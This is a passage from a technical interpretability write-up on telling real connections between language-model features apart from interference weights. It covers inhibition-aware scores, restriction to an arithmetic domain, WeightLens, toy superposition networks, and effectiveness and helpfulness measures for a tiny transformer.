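Suppose the target's other inputs add up to 6 and it is active whenever its total input is above zero. An inhibitor that contributes −1 leaves the target's activation at 5, and the ERA value for that token is −1. One that contributes −5 leaves the activation at 1, and the ERA value is −5. One that contributes −7 switches the target off, so the ERA value is 0. TWERA multiplies each contribution by the target's remaining activation, giving −1 × 5 = −5, −5 × 1 = −5 and −7 × 0 = 0. The first two inhibitors therefore get the same TWERA value, although the second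 is five times as strong, and the third gets zero on both measures.

Ameisen and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model made up an answer therefore requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features off. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active for at least one of the names. This works well when someone already suspects which features are involved. For a more general search, they suggest ablating active features one at a time and seeing which inactive features switch on.

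*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* includes inhibition by comparing, for each token, the target's actual activation with the activation it would have had without the connection. For the inhibitor that contributes −7, the target is at 0 and would otherwise be at 6, so the connection's effect is −6. The paper uses this calculation in Fisher effectiveness, its measure of a connection's effect on the model's output. Fisher effectiveness otherwise gives results quite similar to ERA's.

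Finding inhibition takes far more computation than ERA does. ERA uses only the pairs of features that are active together, about 27,000 per token for the 235 active features in the largest Haiku dictionary. To find inhibition, one must also compare each active source with the inactive targets, which means up to 7 billion pairs per token with 30 million features. The calculation must also apply the target's threshold, so it no longer reduces to the virtual weight multiplied by one stored average.

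### Restricting the table to one domain

Another way to reduce interference is to keep only the features active in a narrow domain and leave their virtual weights unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: *a*+*b*=", with *a* and *b* from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in 18L.

The restriction reduces the search from 50 trillion pairs in the full dictionary to about 4.3 million. If the features' directions were random and evenly spread, only two or three of those pairs would have overlaps beyond five standard deviations. Tiny weights also stay tiny because the method does not multiply them by anything.

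Addition also lets researchers describe a feature exactly, by plotting its activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers. These plots corrected several mistakes. For example, the researchers had thought, based on ordinary text, that one feature represented sums ending in 5. The plot showed that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, which is why the sums ended in 5.

Most of the connections in the restricted table were interpretable. Features for individual numbers fed into lookup-table features, which respond to particular combinations, such as last digits of 6 and 9. Those fed into features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. Features at each stage also promoted matching answers directly. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 received input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

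There is a mathematical reason to expect the middle stage. Suppose a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. Then its inputs for different sums must satisfy

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side would then be positive, so at least one input on the right would be positive too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A network of this kind therefore cannot get from separate numbers to a general sum feature in one step. The lookup-table features provide the extra step, so their place in the table has support beyond the fact that their labels look sensible.

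Interventions on Haiku, which has similar features, supported the same account. On the prompt 36 + 59, reversing the sign of the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate pathways handle the two digits. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, which has no similarly simple explanation. These experiments changed groups of features, so they support the general layout of the circuit but don't test any single virtual weight.

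Restriction works best when the domain is small enough to run every case. It doesn't help find connections that nobody suspects are important, and a feature that matters for addition may have other uses that the prompts never reveal. It also doesn't guarantee that all the remaining pairs interact. For example, a feature for sums ending in 5 and one for sums ending in 6 could both pass the filter without ever being active on the same prompt. Ameisen and colleagues had some success outside arithmetic, finding that Haiku's features for harmful requests received input from features for specific kinds of harm, but for the most part they found the connections across the whole dictionary difficult to understand.

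### Checking candidates by running the model

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the weights only to suggest candidates, and then run the model to check them. Their method, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it. It has three steps:

1. Find tokens whose direct connections to the feature are unusually strong, meaning at least 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2 small, or 4.5 for Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.
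2. Find earlier features whose virtual weights to the feature are at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, and add the tokens that describe those features.
3. Give the model each candidate token on its own, and keep the tokens that activate the feature.

The cut-off in step 2 is permissive, so step 3 has to remove the false leads. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so if the weights were normally distributed noise, about 22 features in every earlier layer would exceed the cut-off in the positive direction. For a Gemma feature that responds to plant-dwelling insects, one of the strongest connections came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages, and the check removed that feature's tokens.

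Another Gemma feature, in layer 20, responds to the word "all". Its strongest direct connections to tokens were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it had an extremely strong connection from a feature in layer 18 whose top tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer 18 feature contributed 8.03 to the input of the layer 20 feature, second only to the 8.91 that came directly from the token "all". For this feature, the largest token weights were misleading, but one of the largest weights between features was a working connection.

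The check can also reject good candidates. For example, a feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws graphs with the matplotlib library. It has a strong connection from a layer 2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", which seems reasonable. But these words alone do not activate the layer 3 feature, so WeightLens discards them. The connection may work only in the context of code, or it may be noise, and testing single tokens cannot distinguish these cases.

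This limits how much of a model the method can describe. WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. Its descriptions were about as good as or better than those from methods based on text that activates the feature, but they more often missed some of the things a feature responds to.

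A successful check shows that a token activates a feature, but the activation could have come through a different connection from the one that suggested the token. Testing the original connection requires removing it and seeing what changes.

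## Testing the rankings in small models where the right answer is known

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of 18L, they could judge the result only by whether the top entries looked sensible. In a small artificial network, the experimenter chooses the task and therefore knows which connections the task requires. Olah and colleagues used such networks to compare ways of ranking virtual weights. They published the work in July 2025 as an informal note, asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and expressed low confidence in all its claims.

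### Two definitions of interference

A ranking can be right or wrong only relative to a definition of interference, and the note gives two.

The ideal-weight definition compares each observed weight with its ideal weight, the one that a network with a dimension for every feature would have. Interference is the difference:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

A single virtual weight can be partly real and partly interference. If the ideal weight is 0.6 and the observed weight is 0.75, then 0.6 is real and 0.15 is interference.

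The ablation definition uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Set one virtual weight to zero, leave all the others alone, and measure the change:

Δ*L* = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and it is an interference weight if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this definition and calls the change in loss, Δ*L*, the weight's helpfulness.

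Nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model. In principle, one could look for them by writing out the whole table of virtual weights, letting every entry change independently, and training further. Interference weights should then fade, because nothing forces them to exist any more. Olah and colleagues point out several complications. If the features are not perfectly clean, keeping some interference weights slightly lowers the loss, so the extra training needs a small penalty on weights. If several tables can change at once, the added capacity may let training alter the features themselves. The network may also learn connections that it did not represent at all while compressed, and the result would then describe a better network rather than the original one.

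### Cases where the definitions disagree

Compression often shrinks real weights. Suppose a circuit should copy a feature with a weight of 1, but the weight in the compressed network is only 0.7. This entry contains interference of −0.3 under the ideal-weight definition but is a real weight under the ablation definition. If the feature's active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, removing the weight raises the mean squared error when the feature is active from 0.03 to 0.33.

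The two definitions differ more sharply when features are correlated. In the Wikipedia experiment by Prieto and colleagues, the network's task was to copy each word's value, so the ideal weight from "December" to "Christmas" was zero. The positive weight between them is therefore pure interference when judged against the ideal weight, but a real weight when judged by whether it helps the network.

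Weights outside the intended circuit can help even when the features are independent. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trained networks with 50 neurons to produce 100 outputs, each meant to be the ReLU of its own input. When many inputs were active at once, the networks computed about half the outputs accurately, while the other half barely responded to their inputs. The networks seemed to give these weaker outputs positive weights from the other features, which on average added a roughly constant amount, like a bias. A hand-built network that did this matched or beat the trained ones.

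A short calculation shows why it helps. Each input is active with probability *p*, with values spread evenly from −1 to 1 when active, so the average correct output is *p*/4. Always answering zero gives a mean squared error of *p*/6, and always answering *p*/4 lowers the error by *p*²/16. That is a 37.5% reduction when every input is active but less than 0.4% at *p* = 0.01, so it hardly matters when features are rare. The intended circuit has no connections between different features, so these weights are interference by the ideal-weight definition, although the network does better with them.

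The ablation definition is the more natural choice for finding out what a given network relies on, but its result for one weight depends on all the others. Suppose two features are always active together at the same strength, and their weights to some third feature are +0.5 and −0.5. Removing either weight alone would distort the third feature and raise the loss, so both count as real, even though removing both would change nothing.

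### A hundred copying circuits in 20 dimensions

The first toy network in the note is the one Elhage and colleagues used in 2022:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *W* compresses the 100 feature values in *x* to 20 numbers, and *W*ᵀ expands those to 100 readouts. The network then adds a bias *b* and applies the ReLU. Each feature is active on 2% of inputs, so an input has two active features on average, and about 60% of inputs have at least two.

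The network can be read as 100 copying circuits that share a 20-dimensional bottleneck. Its virtual weights are then the 10,000 entries of *U* = *W*ᵀ*W*. Ideally, the 100 diagonal entries would be 1 and the other 9,900 would be 0, but 20 dimensions are too few for that. If every feature's direction had length one, the typical size of the off-diagonal entries would be at least 0.20, by the Welch bound.

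Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the unfinished network looked more like a language model. They plotted a histogram of the entries of *U*, coloured by Δ*L*. It resembled a histogram Anthropic researchers had made of the connections in a one-layer language model from a feature for Hebrew text to every possible next token. There, most tokens formed a large central cluster, and Hebrew characters formed a second cluster at higher positive weights. Δ*L* shows which entries of the toy network are interference, so the resemblance supports the idea that the language model's central cluster is interference too. The support is fairly weak, since many processes produce a large cluster near zero.

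With full training, the histogram depends on how common the features are. At a density of 0.25, features formed regular pentagons, so the overlaps within a group were about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. At a density of 0.001, there was no tidy shape, but the interference weights seemed to have an upper limit. If language models had a limit like that, we could use a size threshold to find at least the strongest real connections.

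### Comparing two training runs

Olah and colleagues then trained a second copy of the network with a different random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the sampled data. They plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still did not match.

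Two networks trained on the same task need the same useful connections, but the placement of the other features depends on accidents of initialisation and sampling. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence that a connection is useful, and one can measure this agreement without knowing the ideal weights or running ablations.

Comparing the two networks can filter out a lot of noise. Suppose 1% of the 9,900 interference weights, or 99, are large enough to look real in any one network. If the two networks are independent, only about one of these will look real in both.

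Olah and colleagues credit Josh Batson, also at Anthropic, with discovering this pattern in language models. He compared the connections from features to output tokens in two one-layer models that differed only in their random seed. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, the connections to Arabic tokens were strong in both models, while most of the others were uncorrelated between the two.

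The test is difficult to apply to a larger model because it needs a second model, which is expensive, and a way to match features between the two. Feature 12 in one toy network corresponds to feature 12 in the other, but dictionaries fitted to two language models list their features in different orders and may not contain the same ones.

Even two dictionaries for the same model can differ considerably, and connections can't be compared for features that have no match in the other dictionary. For the language model Llama 3 8B, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries trained with different seeds. Larger dictionaries tend to agree less. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of entries had a match in a second run for dictionaries of 512 features, compared with 54.5% for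 dictionaries of 32,768.

The missing features may be the less important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted 96 dictionaries to the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many appeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable features did much less harm to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

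Testing for interference requires retraining the model itself. Retraining only the dictionary might take less compute, but it would leave the model's own directions unchanged. If both dictionaries recovered the same two features accurately, the virtual weight between those features would be the same in both, whether it was real or not.

Agreement between networks can also mislead, because if the data cause some of the interference, it should appear in every run. Two features that never occur together may end up pointing in opposite directions in both networks, giving both the same large negative weight, which never affects anything. Olah and colleagues trained a network with two sets of 100 features, where only one set could be active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. Real weights can also differ between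 two networks if they solve the same task with different circuits.

### A circuit whose real weights can be small

Copying is an easy case because every real weight should be 1. In language models, real connections have many different strengths, and some are no larger than interference, as with the base64 feature. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying circuit with a more complicated one:

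*y* = ReLU(*Ax* + *v*)

The table *A* contains the ideal weights from 128 input features to 128 outputs. It consists of eight blocks of 16 features, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, each connection exists with probability 0.1 and has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 real connections among 16,384 input-output pairs. The constant *v* is −0.1, so an output is active only if its total input is more than 0.1.

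The network must reproduce this circuit through 16 dimensions. It uses one matrix to compress the inputs and another to produce the outputs, because the connection from *a* to *b* can differ from the connection from *b* to *a*. Each input is active 30% of the time, so about 38 are active at once, more than twice the number of dimensions. A typical language model is far less crowded, with a few hundred active features sharing thousands of dimensions.

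In the trained network, real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so no size threshold could separate them. A high threshold would discard weak real connections, and a low one would let in strong interference. The design makes some overlap inevitable, since a tenth of the ideal weights are below 0.1. The experiment shows that a size threshold can fail, but it doesn't measure how badly one fails in a language model.

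Olah and colleagues had trouble finding settings that produced this result. With some choices of *A* and *v*, two runs settled on the same arrangement, so even the interference matched. With others, the runs differed greatly in which weights they included or left out entirely. The settings they used avoided both problems only if they stopped training before it converged.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the network in *Matryoshka attribution*. They matched the original behaviour consistently across learning rates and initial scales once they fixed the compressing matrix at its random starting values and trained only the other matrix. This supports the basic finding, although a network with a fixed random compression may have more interference than one that learns its compression.

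Small details of a toy model's design can change its results. Bhagat and colleagues studied a 50-neuron network that at first seemed to compute 100 functions at once when its inputs were rare. They then discovered that its architecture was mixing other inputs into the correct answers. Without the mixing, the network did no better on rare inputs than one that computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the other 50.

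### Scoring the rankings

Both definitions are impractical to apply to every weight in a large model. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs in which one feature comes before the other. Finding the ideal weights would mean training a table with one weight per pair, which would take up 900 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The ablation definition needs less memory but requires a separate test for every weight. Olah and colleagues therefore asked how well scores that need less computation could do in the 128-feature network.

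The small-model tests compared four rankings. The first uses the virtual weight alone. ERA and TWERA multiply that weight by measures of joint activity. The fourth, frequency, uses how often the source and target are active together, regardless of the weight between them. Frequency is the control that was missing from the 18L comparison, because it shows how well a ranking can do with joint activity alone.

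They used the ablation definition as the right answer, counting a weight as real if Δ*L* was more than 0.0001. They measured precision, the share of selected weights that are real, and recall, the share of real weights that were selected. Taking more weights from the top of a ranking raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Recall treats every real weight as equally important, although some matter far more than others. Olah and colleagues therefore also plotted precision against "loss gain", the sum of Δ*L* over the selected weights. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a ranking's top 40 weights come from these groups:

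| Group | Number of weights | Δ*L* of each | Number in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong real weights | 20 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Weak real weights | 180 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| Interference weights | 16,184 | 0 | 10 |

Precision is 75%, because 30 of the 40 selected weights are real. Recall is only 15%, because the ranking misses 170 of the 200 real weights. But the selection has a loss gain of 0.202 out of a possible 0.236, or 86%. Loss gain is the more lenient measure because scores that take little compute tend to miss weak weights, which contribute little to it.

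Olah and colleagues found the results much more promising when measured by loss gain than by precision and recall. They concluded only that scores that take little compute may be usable in large models where the exact definitions can't be used. Loss gain is suitable for finding the main connections, but it can fail to show that a rare ability has disappeared if that ability depends on many weak connections.

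Loss gain also sums the effects of removing weights one at a time, but an analyst simplifying a network removes thousands at once. Arora and colleagues object that the sum ignores interactions between weights. In their version of the test, they kept the top-ranked weights, set all the others to zero at once, and measured the resulting loss.

They also added two kinds of ranking that use gradients, the rates at which the loss changes as a weight changes. Expected Gradients averages a weight's gradient over random points between removal and full strength. Matryoshka attribution learns a score for every weight. At each training step, it randomly chooses how many weights to keep, weakens the lower-scoring ones, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

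Both did far better than the four scores that take little compute. A gradient-averaging method recovered the connections in *A* best, and both methods' rankings came close to ranking by Δ*L* itself. When the researchers removed weights together, one version of Matryoshka attribution kept the loss lowest. Removing some of the interference weights brought the loss below that of the intact network, as one would expect if those weights were harmful.

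Matryoshka attribution had an advantage in the removal test, because its training minimises the same loss that the test measures. It needs a score for every virtual weight, so it would have the same storage problem in a large model. The toy network may also put ERA and TWERA at a disadvantage, because they were designed to filter out large weights between features that are never active together, and here any two inputs are active together 9% of the time.

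Even a known circuit is an imperfect standard for judging a ranking. Suppose the only ideal connection to some output has a strength of 0.05. The source is never above 1, so the input never reaches 0.1 and the output is always zero. The connection exists in *A*, but no network could learn it from data, so it doesn't matter if a ranking leaves it out.

### When two features share one weight

The ideal-weight definition treats an observed weight as a real component plus noise from other connections. This matches the sum in Anthropic's 2023 note on weight superposition, but Olah and colleagues now doubt that compression always works by addition.

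In their example, the circuit must double each of two features. The network has only one dimension for both, so it represents them in opposite directions. The dimension holds *f* when the first feature has value *f*, and −*f* when the second does. Multiplying by 2 gives 2*f* or −2*f*. One readout keeps only positive values, and the other keeps only negative values and flips their sign. A single weight of 2 therefore doubles both features correctly, provided that they are not active together.

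Under the additive account, the first feature's ideal weight contributes 2, and the second feature's contributes 2 × (−1) × (−1), which is also 2, because its direction is reversed on both the input and the output side. The sum is 4, a weight that would quadruple both features. The right weight is 2, the maximum of the two contributions rather than their sum, and Olah and colleagues suspect that compression often works more like taking the maximum. The 2023 note had already observed that weights, unlike features, seemed able to interfere in a helpful way.

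Treating the shared weight as a single component could avoid the problem in this example. Features at other angles share weights only partly and need different values, so there may be no single component to find. Olah and colleagues say this happens in their 128-feature network.

If sharing is not additive, the difference between an observed weight and its ideal weight is not simply noise that leaked in from other connections. The ideal weights also become harder to recover mathematically. Compressed sensing, a family of methods for reconstructing mostly-zero data from a few measurements, requires each measurement to be a weighted sum of the original values, so it would not directly apply even though the ideal table is mostly zeros.

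The ablation definition does not depend on how the weights came to be shared. In the doubling example, the virtual weight from each feature to its own output is 2, and removing it destroys that output. The weight from each feature to the other's output is −2, and removing it helps when both features are active and otherwise makes no difference. Olah and colleagues suggest measuring Δ*L* for a small sample of weights in a real model to check the scores that take less compute.

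## Measuring what each connection does in a trained transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports a kind of test that Olah and colleagues suggested, removing single weights from a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. It scores connections on effectiveness, which is how much a connection changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, which is whether the change makes them better or worse.

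### The model and its 331 million connections

The 2.9-million-parameter transformer has four attention heads, an MLP layer of 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no normalisation and no bias terms, so every route between two components is a fixed product of matrices. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when they stopped.

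They then fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP layer. The transcoder does not reproduce the layer perfectly, so they added the remaining error back on every token without assigning it to any connection. The expanded model therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

Its connections fall into six families, three of which lead to logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token):

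| Family | What a weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to logits | A current token or position to a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Direct to features | A current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Attention to logits | A token or position that a head attends to, to a possible next token | 83.9 million |
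| Attention to features | A token or position that a head attends to, to a transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores | A token or position to another that it may attend to | 104.9 million |

The last three families are larger because each of the four heads has its own table.

Training could not set these weights independently. For example, the 16.8 million direct weights from current tokens to next tokens come from two matrices with only 2.1 million entries in total, so changing one weight changes many others. These token-to-token weights are also useful evidence because tokens need no feature dictionary, so if a weight between two tokens makes no sense, badly chosen features cannot be the reason.

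### Deriving the two scores

The calculation is simplest for a weight that leads directly to a logit. Suppose the weight is *w* and its source has activation *s*. The connection then adds *sw* to the logit of one possible next token, the target. Let *p* be the probability the intact model assigns to the target.

The model gets its probabilities by exponentiating every logit and dividing by the total. Removing the connection multiplies the target's term by e^(−*sw*) and leaves the other terms alone, so the total changes by a factor of

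*r* = 1 − *p*(1 − e^(−*sw*))

The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Without the connection, the loss changes by log *r* if some other token comes next, and by log *r* + *sw* if the target does. Helpfulness is the average of this change over the text:

helpfulness = E[ log(1 − *p*(1 − e^(−*sw*))) + *sw* × 1(target) ]

Here E is the average over all tokens, and 1(target) is 1 when the target comes next and 0 otherwise. A positive value means the loss rises without the connection, so the connection helps.

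Effectiveness ignores which token really came next. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's predictions with and without the connection. This is the same change in loss, averaged as if the next token were a random draw from the model's own predictions. The target would then come next with probability *p*, so

KL divergence = log *r* + *p* × *sw*

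When *sw* is small, log *r* is approximately −*p* × *sw* + ½(*sw*)²*p*(1 − *p*). The first part cancels, and averaging over the text gives

Fisher effectiveness = ½*w*² E[*s*²*p*(1 − *p*)]

The name comes from Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a distribution is to small changes in its parameters, in this case the logits. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the model is nearly certain that the target will or won't come next, because a small change in the logit then hardly changes the probabilities. The weight is outside the average, so the researchers could collect the averages for all weights of this kind in a single pass through the text. They used about 537 million tokens.

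### A worked example

Suppose a token appears once in every 1,000 tokens of text. It has activation 1 when it appears, and its weight to some target is 0.5. The model gives that target a probability of 0.1 each time. The effectiveness is

½ × 0.5² × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.000011 nats per token

Now suppose the same token has a weight of 3 to a target with a probability of one in a million. Its effectiveness is about 0.0000000045 nats. This weight is six times as large as the first but about 2,500 times less effective.

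To calculate the helpfulness of the first weight, we also need to know how often the target really follows the source. Here *r* is 1 − 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 0.961, and its logarithm is −0.040. Each time the target follows, the formula adds 0.5:

| How often the target follows the source | Helpfulness each time the source appears | Helpfulness per token of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.060 | +0.000060 |
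| 10% | +0.010 | +0.000010 |
| 5% | −0.015 | −0.000015 |
| Never | −0.040 | −0.000040 |

The effectiveness is the same in all four rows. The connection raises the target's probability from 6.3% to 10%, which improves the predictions only if the target follows more than about 8% of the time.

### How a harmful weight can persist through training

Subtracting one formula from the other shows where harm comes from:

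helpfulness = KL divergence + *w* × E[*s* × (1(target) − *p*)]

The second term compares how often the target occurs with how often the model predicts it, counting each token in proportion to the source's activation. The average in that term is, apart from its sign, the slope of the loss as *w* changes. If training could adjust only this weight, it would therefore continue until the average reached zero. Helpfulness would then equal the KL divergence, which is never negative.

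So once training had finished, no weight it could set freely would be harmful on the training data. Something must have kept a harmful weight from its best value. The obvious explanation is that the weight shares dimensions with other weights, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that nothing else would explain a large weight to a token that never follows. Unfinished training could also be a cause in this model, whose loss was still falling, but it is less likely to explain a weight that is both large and wrong.

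### Why helpfulness is expensive to measure

Most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others. In the 10% row of the table, the connection has an effect of +0.46 when the target follows and −0.04 when it doesn't. The average is 0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so it takes about 900 appearances of the source, or 900,000 tokens of text, for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

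When a target occurs about as often as the model predicts, the number of tokens needed to determine a weight's sign is roughly 8 divided by the weight's effectiveness. Only 15% of the weights in the tiny model have an effectiveness above 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, and a weight at that threshold would need about ten billion tokens. Fewer tokens can be enough for a weight that is far from its best value, because the second term in the formula can be much larger than the KL divergence.

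The researchers used a billion tokens for each weight in their random samples. The values for separate batches of 16,384 tokens typically spread widely on both sides of zero, even when the researchers were confident that a weight's overall average was positive.

For weights that lead to logits, each token is easy to process because the formula needs only numbers that the model has already computed. The other three families, which hold about 210 million weights, have no such formula, because removing a weight into a feature changes that feature's activation and, through it, the logits of many tokens at once.

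Effectiveness for these weights uses the change in the feature's activation, Δ*f*, and the vector *v* of the feature's weights to all the logits:

Fisher effectiveness = ½ E[(Δ*f*)² × variance of *v*]

The variance weights each entry of *v* by the model's predicted probability for that token. If a feature raises the logit of every plausible token by the same amount, the variance is zero, because the probabilities don't change.

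The change Δ*f* depends on the feature's threshold for excitatory connections as well as inhibitory ones. Suppose a feature outputs its input when the input is above 1, and otherwise outputs 0. If the input is 1.5 and one connection supplies 0.8 of it, removing the connection leaves 0.7 and switches the feature off. Δ*f* is then 1.5, almost twice what the connection supplied.

Removing a weight from an attention score is more complicated still, because a head's attention always adds up to 1, so lowering it at one position raises it at all the others. The effect on the output depends on the difference between what the head reads at that position and its average over all positions. Moving attention between positions with identical contents therefore doesn't change the output. To approximate the effect, the researchers ignored cases where a feature switches on or off and treated repeated uses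 of the same weight in one text as independent.

### When the largest weights mislead

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting that "E" follows "IN". Three paths contribute to the logits: the direct path from the current token and its position, the attention path and the MLP path. The direct path contributes most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest total logit because all three paths contribute fairly strongly to it, while each of the other tokens gets less from the other two paths.

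The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, any effect of this weight is harmful. But the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top targets are also plausible endings in capital letters. Sorting by helpfulness gives mostly the same top few targets.

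The virtual weights from "IN" roughly follow a normal curve, and their median is about a third of the maximum. The effectiveness values span ten orders of magnitude, and their median is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum, so the few most effective weights are much easier to pick out. However, the values have no gap, so any cut-off between working connections and the rest is a matter of choice.

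For some features, the size of a weight is a good guide to whether the connection is useful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights are to the East Asian full stop and to fragments that begin the encoding of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights are to tokens such as " European" and " fran", which seldom belong in Chinese text. The large positive weights are among the helpful ones, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list, so dismissing large weights here would discard good evidence.

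One feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting the feature's weights by effectiveness moves them down the list, but the most harmful weights are still mixed with helpful ones near the top.

This is because, in the formulas, effectiveness depends on *w*² and on the model's own predictions, so it cannot distinguish a connection that pushes towards the right token from one that pushes just as hard towards the wrong one. In the worked example, the weight had the same effectiveness whether its target followed 20% of the time or never. A sensible-looking list of effective weights can therefore still contain mistakes that the model makes regularly.

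### A feature controlled by inhibition

Another feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in code that declares one item after another, as in Java or C#. It is weakly active on a few other whitespace tokens. The largest positive direct weights into it come from positions in the text. The weight from the newline token is positive but small, and the whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. Someone reading only the largest weights would conclude that the feature depends on position.

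Position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention. Across 271 stretches of text, the two contributions almost exactly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. Their sum is at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The large position weights therefore contribute little more than a constant.

The most effective and most helpful direct weights into the feature come from whitespace and newline tokens. They make sense once attention is included. Newlines and other whitespace attend to similar tokens in the surrounding code, such as "public" and ");", so they receive similar input from attention. The negative direct weights prevent most whitespace tokens from activating the feature.

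For example, suppose the feature needs an input of at least 5 to activate, and attention supplies 6 at every newline and tab in a block of code. If the newline's direct weight is +0.2 and the tab's is −3, the total inputs are 6.2 and 3, so only the newline activates the feature. The tab's negative weight makes the feature specific to newlines, while the newline's small positive weight matters little because 6 is already enough.

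ERA would give the tab's connection a score of zero, as it does for any inhibitor that keeps its target off. A list of direct weights can also omit the main input to a feature. In this case, the list shows which tokens suppress the feature, but one has to look at attention to learn what activates it.

### The most effective connections help

To see whether these patterns hold across the whole model, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from the six families. They sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale of effectiveness rank, so they picked as many weights from ranks 1,000 to 10,000 as from ranks 1 million to 10 million. A uniform sample would have contained almost none of the most effective weights.

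The weights with the lowest effectiveness necessarily had almost no helpfulness. Those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Sorting by the size of the virtual weight produced a similar gap in only some families.

This pattern arises from training. A harmful weight with a large effect raises the loss noticeably, so training pushes strongly to correct it, even if that makes other weights somewhat worse. It pushes much less to correct a weight that barely affects the output.

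An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the connections at the top of an effectiveness ranking are working ones. Further down, effectiveness still shows that a connection does something, but a separate test is needed to tell whether it helps or harms. The sample does not show exactly where the safe range ends, and with at most a few hundred weights per family, it cannot rule out rare harmful weights near the top. Harmful weights can also rank high within a single feature. The French feature's harmful weights were among its own most effective, though not among the most effective in the model.

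### How many connections remain

The logarithmic sample contains far too many effective weights to show what share of all weights is helpful, so the researchers drew a second sample of 7,765 weights at random and measured each one over a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and about 13% had none. The sampling error on the first figure is about one percentage point. If 47.6% of the whole model's weights were helpful, there would be about 158 million helpful weights, more than 50 times the number of parameters in the original transformer.

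That number is a poor estimate of how many connections do useful work. Among sampled weights with any effect, about 55% helped and 45% hurt, which is close to the even split that random signs would give. Under the formula, a weight can help by accident. If a target never follows a source, any negative weight between them helps slightly, because it lowers the probability of a token that is always wrong. Half of all random weights to such targets would therefore count as helpful.

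Requiring statistical significance removes only some of these weights. Tens of percent of the sampled weights still qualified as helpful when their 95% confidence interval had to exclude zero. With a billion tokens, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

They therefore also compared the weights with a minimum effect size. A model that gave all 4,096 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 8.32 nats. The trained model's loss on new text is 3.38, an improvement of 4.94. Dividing this improvement equally among 331 million weights gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats each, a rough standard for an equal contribution. Given a minimum effect, a weight is helpful if its whole confidence interval is above that value, harmful if the whole interval is below its negative, practically zero if the interval lies between the two, and uncertain otherwise.

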